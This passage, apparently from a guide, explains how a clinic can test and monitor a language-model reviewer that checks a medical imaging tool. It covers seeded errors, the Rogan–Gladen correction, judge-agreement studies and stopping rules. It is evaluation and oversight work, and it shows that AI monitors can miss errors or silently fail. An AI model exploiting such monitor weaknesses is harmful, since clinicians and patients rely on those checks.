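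The clinic needs a separate rate for each type of error, which makes the shortage of test errors worse. With ten errors of one type, the margin of error grows to about 26 percentage points. Even catching all ten proves little, since a reviewer that misses a quarter of such errors would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Correction records can supply test cases with less effort. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected natural errors from 4,480 radiology reports that had records of later changes. An eye clinic could do the same with masks that doctors have redrawn. But these records contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so the reviewer may do better on them than on missed mistakes.

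### Adding seeded errors

To test rare types of error, the clinic can take correct outputs and break them in known ways. For the eye clinic, the seeds could include these:

| Seeded error | How to make it | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped side | Attach the left eye's mask to the right eye's record | Code |
| Deleted step | Remove the lesion detector's run and its output | Code |
| Altered mask | Shrink or stretch the cup until the ratio changes by more than 0.10 | The reviewer, using the photograph |
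| Plausible wrong grade | Replace "moderate" with "mild" and adjust the five probabilities to match | The reviewer, if the photograph or the lesion list contradicts the grade |

*MID* (2026), which proposes a measure of segmentation quality, also describes a method for damaging masks. The method deforms the boundary, shrinks or enlarges the mask, adds false patches, or removes slices from a 3D mask, each at three levels of severity. Testing at several levels helps the clinic find the smallest error that the reviewer reliably catches.

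Comparisons between types of error are fairest when each type is inserted into the same set of outputs. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues made four copies of each of 256 radiology reports and put a different type of error in each copy. A clinic that does this should also test the unaltered originals to measure how often the reviewer flags a correct output.

Someone also has to check that each seeded error is actually in the report, because if it is missing, the test will count a correct approval as a miss. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), researchers asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to write reports with specified errors. Two doctors found the intended error in 95% of the reports meant to confuse left and right, but in only 63% of those meant to contain a wrong negation. Statistical checks may not reveal such problems. In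 a case described in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit had cut off some of the generated texts, and four robustness checks made the resulting false finding look more convincing.

The seeded errors should go through the whole system, since a reviewer can detect an error without triggering any action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its language-model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality gate failed none of them, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. The judge's form also had no category for mistakes in the order or its confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about such mistakes under "brand voice".

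### Why seeded errors may be easier to catch

Testers usually add seeded errors to randomly chosen images, most of which are easy to read. Natural errors tend to occur on blurred or unusual photographs, which the reviewer may also misread. In a natural error, the contour may also follow something visible, such as a blood vessel that the segmenter marked as the edge of the cup, while an artificially shrunken contour may follow no visible edge.

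Planted errors also tend to be simpler and less varied than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the bugs written by language models were single, textbook mistakes. Real students' bugs were more varied, and 28% fell into an "other" category. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review scientific papers all did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions planted by a language model.

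The best medical comparison of seeded and natural errors is in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o (2024) on X-ray reports that confused left and right. The model caught 847 of 889 seeded errors (95%) and 107 of 120 natural ones (89%). The true gap may be wider, because 102 of the natural errors came from the data that the researchers used to develop the prompt.

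The share of flags that identified real errors fell much further, from 98% on the seeded set to 22% on real reports from another hospital branch. Most of this drop came from the lower error rate in the real reports, although Weng and colleagues present it as a gap between synthetic and real data. Half of the seeded reports contained an error, compared with 1% of the real ones. At that lower rate, the share would have fallen to about 32% even if GPT-4o had performed as it did on the seeded set. The rest of the drop came mainly from its false-flag rate, which rose from 2.0% to 3.2%.

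*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used both kinds of test. DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, caught 84% of 64 seeded errors when its prompt included examples, and 61% when it didn't. On 800 real reports, 117 of its roughly 207 flags (57%) were real errors. The 57% can't be compared with the 84%, because it doesn't account for the errors that DeepSeek-R1 missed.

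A clinic can make its seeded errors more realistic by placing them on difficult photographs and matching their size to that of natural errors. It can also use masks from an earlier, weaker version of the segmenter, much as Chen and colleagues used masks from ten stages of a model's training. Even then, the clinic should treat the catch rate on seeded errors as an optimistic estimate of the catch rate on natural ones.

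### Comparing the reviewer with simpler options

A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors random flagging would catch. In the running example, the reviewer flags 267 of 1,000 outputs and catches 39 of the 50 errors. Flagging 267 outputs at random would catch about 13, so the reviewer catches about three times as many. The comparison requires the same number of random flags as reviewer flags, as with the random gate in the glaucoma experiment. The clinic should also compare the final answers with those it would get without any review, since a flag can lead to a bad correction.

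Rules are the toughest comparison, because they may do most of the job at little cost. Weng and colleagues tested several methods on 1,804 real reports, 18 of which contained an error:

| Method | Errors caught (of 18) | Correct reports flagged (of 1,786) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 10 | 2 |
| Rules adjusted to the radiologists' writing styles | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 |
| GPT-4o standardises the wording, then rules check it | 16 | 7 |

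GPT-4o alone caught two more errors than the adjusted rules, but it also raised 55 more false flags. Using it only to tidy the text still caught the two extra errors and removed most of the false flags. With just 18 errors, the difference in errors caught could be due to chance, but the difference in false flags is too large to be.

### Estimating the tool's error rate from the flags

Once the reviewer is running, the clinic can count its flags at no extra cost. The flag rate is not the tool's error rate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed errors. If e is the tool's error rate, s the catch rate and f the false-flag rate, then:

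flag rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

e = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

If the reviewer flags 26.7% of outputs, with s at 78% and f at 24%, then e is 0.027 / 0.54, or 5%.

Small mistakes in f can ruin the estimate:

| Catch rate used | False-flag rate used | Implied error rate |
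|---|---|---|
| 78% | 24% | 5.0% |
| 73% | 24% | 5.5% |
| 83% | 24% | 4.6% |
| 78% | 22% | 8.4% |
| 78% | 26% | 1.3% |
| 78% | 27% | −0.6%, which is impossible |

The false-flag rate matters so much because it applies to the 95% of outputs that are correct, while the catch rate applies only to the 5% that are wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in s and f. If the clinic measured both on its 1,000 checked outputs, the formula gives 5% plus or minus about 5 points, no matter how many flags the clinic counts afterwards. The experts' check of those 1,000 outputs alone gives 5% plus or minus 1.4 points. The correction is therefore a poor substitute for expert checks when the tool makes few errors and the reviewer raises many false flags.

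The flag rate can still reveal a large change between expert checks. If the segmenter's error rate rose from 5% to 15%, the flag rate would rise from 26.7% to 32.1%, which the clinic could probably notice within a month of 800 outputs. This works only if s and f stay the same, and it fails if the reviewer never flags anything. The food-ordering gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where people found 23 defects, and Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that no correction can recover an error rate from zero flags.

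A clinic also can't assume that the reviewer's error rates measured with one tool apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the correction put it 33 points behind when Fiedler used one shared set of error rates for the judge, Mistral Large. The judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. A clinic that buys a new segmenter therefore has to measure the reviewer again on the new segmenter's errors.

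### How well language-model judges agree with doctors

Most medical validation studies of LLM judges test them on written text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied greatly by task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026) covered 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The low figures are partly due to using doctors' judgments as the reference, since doctors agreed with one another about as poorly on the complex tasks. Thirteen of the 49 studies used no expert validators, and none tested whether a judge stayed stable over time.

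A model's agreement with clinicians also varies by criterion. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five open models from 2023 and 2024 judged answers to patients' questions. The models matched the clinicians' labels 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether it left something out. For this reason, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

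Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges using different models were all more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.5 (2026) accepted 17 that this clinician had rejected. When approval from at least two of the four judges was enough, 16 answers that the clinician had rejected still passed. Requiring approval from all four roughly halved that number, but one of the judges did about as well alone.

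The choice of rating scale can change a reviewer's verdict. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, asked Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) to rate how complete a summary was. The model gave the same summary 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults both times. A yes-or-no question about a defined error avoids this problem.

### The audit of November 2026

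The broadest test of how prompts and scoring formats affect these judges is by Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They compared six open models, all from 2025, with clinicians' ratings of German hospital texts. The texts and tasks differed by format. For each format, the researchers then took one of the best-performing judges and worked out what would change if it replaced the experts:

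| Format | Judge's task | Effect of replacing the experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Rate a summary on several criteria | 57.2% of ratings changed (48.5–64.8) |
| Choice | Pick the better of two discharge summaries | 41.7% of the winners changed (26.9–58.4) |
| Pass or fail | Decide whether a section of a patient letter contains an error | 10% of major or critical errors missed (5–18) |

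The pass-or-fail task is the closest of the three to reviewing a tool. Its catch rate ranged from 13% to 90% across all models and prompts. The 90% looks better than the results of the other two tasks, but the researchers picked that judge using the same data they used to report its performance, so it may do worse on new letters. It also raised many false flags.

The prompt that produced this catch rate contained the detailed rules used to train the human raters, but the same rules made every model's scores less accurate in the first format. Adding examples to the prompt raised one model's catch rate by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. With the detailed rules, a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering caught 62% of the errors, compared with 90% for the version that doesn't,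 though the reasoning version raised fewer false flags.

Pakull and colleagues also report that judges' scores differed most from the experts' where the experts all agreed, but the measure they used penalises any deviation more heavily when the experts are unanimous. The average size of the scoring error fell slightly as expert agreement rose. The study used different texts for each format, so the results can't separate the effect of the format from that of the text, and it didn't include the strongest commercial models.

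### Why agreement on text doesn't carry over to masks

A model that judges prose well may still review segmentation masks poorly, because reviewing a mask requires finding an edge in a photograph rather than comparing words with other words or a rubric. Masks also allow a stricter test than opinions of overall quality, because code can measure the error against a reference mask, as Chen and colleagues did. A classifier's probabilities need a different test because their calibration can be measured only over many patients.

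The agreement statistics from text studies can also make a useless reviewer look good. If 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a reviewer that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Gwet's AC1, the agreement coefficient that Pakull and colleagues used for pass-or-fail verdicts, would also be about 0.95, which counts as "almost perfect". Cohen's kappa, another common coefficient, would be zero. Test results should therefore include the catch rate, which would also be zero here.

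### Checking the reviewer in use

The measured rates apply to one combination of tool, reviewer model, prompt and drawing style, so the clinic should keep all four fixed. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing the model version, prompt, random seed and time with every verdict, so that anyone can later trace how the system reached it. If the reviewer runs on a company's servers, the clinic also needs notice before the company changes or withdraws the model version.

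After any change to the tool or the reviewer, the clinic should rerun its stored cases and compare each verdict with the previous one, because two versions can have the same catch rate but miss different errors. If the tool has changed, the clinic also needs a fresh sample of the tool's natural errors. The clinic should hide some of the stored cases from whoever adjusts the prompt, so that they don't gradually fit the prompt to the test.

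Counting flags won't reveal every failure. Suppose the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches drops from 78% to 40%, while everything else stays the same. The flag rate falls only from 26.7% to 24.8%, which looks like ordinary variation, but the share of passed outputs that are wrong rises from 1.5% to 4%.

Experts have to keep checking a random sample of the outputs that the reviewer passes. At two per working day, they will check 200 in about five months. They should find about three errors in those 200 if the reviewer is still performing as well as it did in testing, and about eight if it now catches only 40% of errors.

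The clinic can turn this into a stopping rule, such as pausing the reviewer if 200 passed outputs contain seven or more errors. A reviewer that still works would trigger this rule about 3% of the time, and one that had dropped to 40% would trigger it about 70% of the time. Lowering the limit to five would raise those figures to about 18% and 90%. A single miss that harms a patient should also trigger a pause. The clinic has to decide in advance who can pause the reviewer and who will check the outputs during a pause, because doctors may have grown used to its approval.

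Some researchers have used language-model agents to do the monitoring itself. In *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025), agents running on GPT-4.1 (2025) tracked 18 image classifiers and retrained the eight whose performance fell by more than 5% on at least one measure. However, six of the eight used datasets that the researchers had split at random, so changes in patients or scanners over time could not have caused those drops. A fixed 5% limit can also cause false alarms. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% takes two tests of 100 images each, its accuracy will be at least 5 points lower on the second test about one time in seven by chance.

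The system also needs correct diagnoses for comparison, and in many clinics these arrive late or never. Language models could extract some of them from radiologists' reports, as in the studies of bleeding detectors. The comparison is simple arithmetic that runs in ordinary code, and Tzanis and Klontzas didn't test whether the agents did better than a plain script.

Regulators also expect monitoring after launch. Tzanis and Klontzas cite Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires this monitoring for high-risk AI systems, and US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows makers to update medical AI within limits set in advance. A hospital that adds its own reviewer to a commercial tool should ask the regulator whether the reviewer is itself a medical device and whether adding it changes the tool's approved use.
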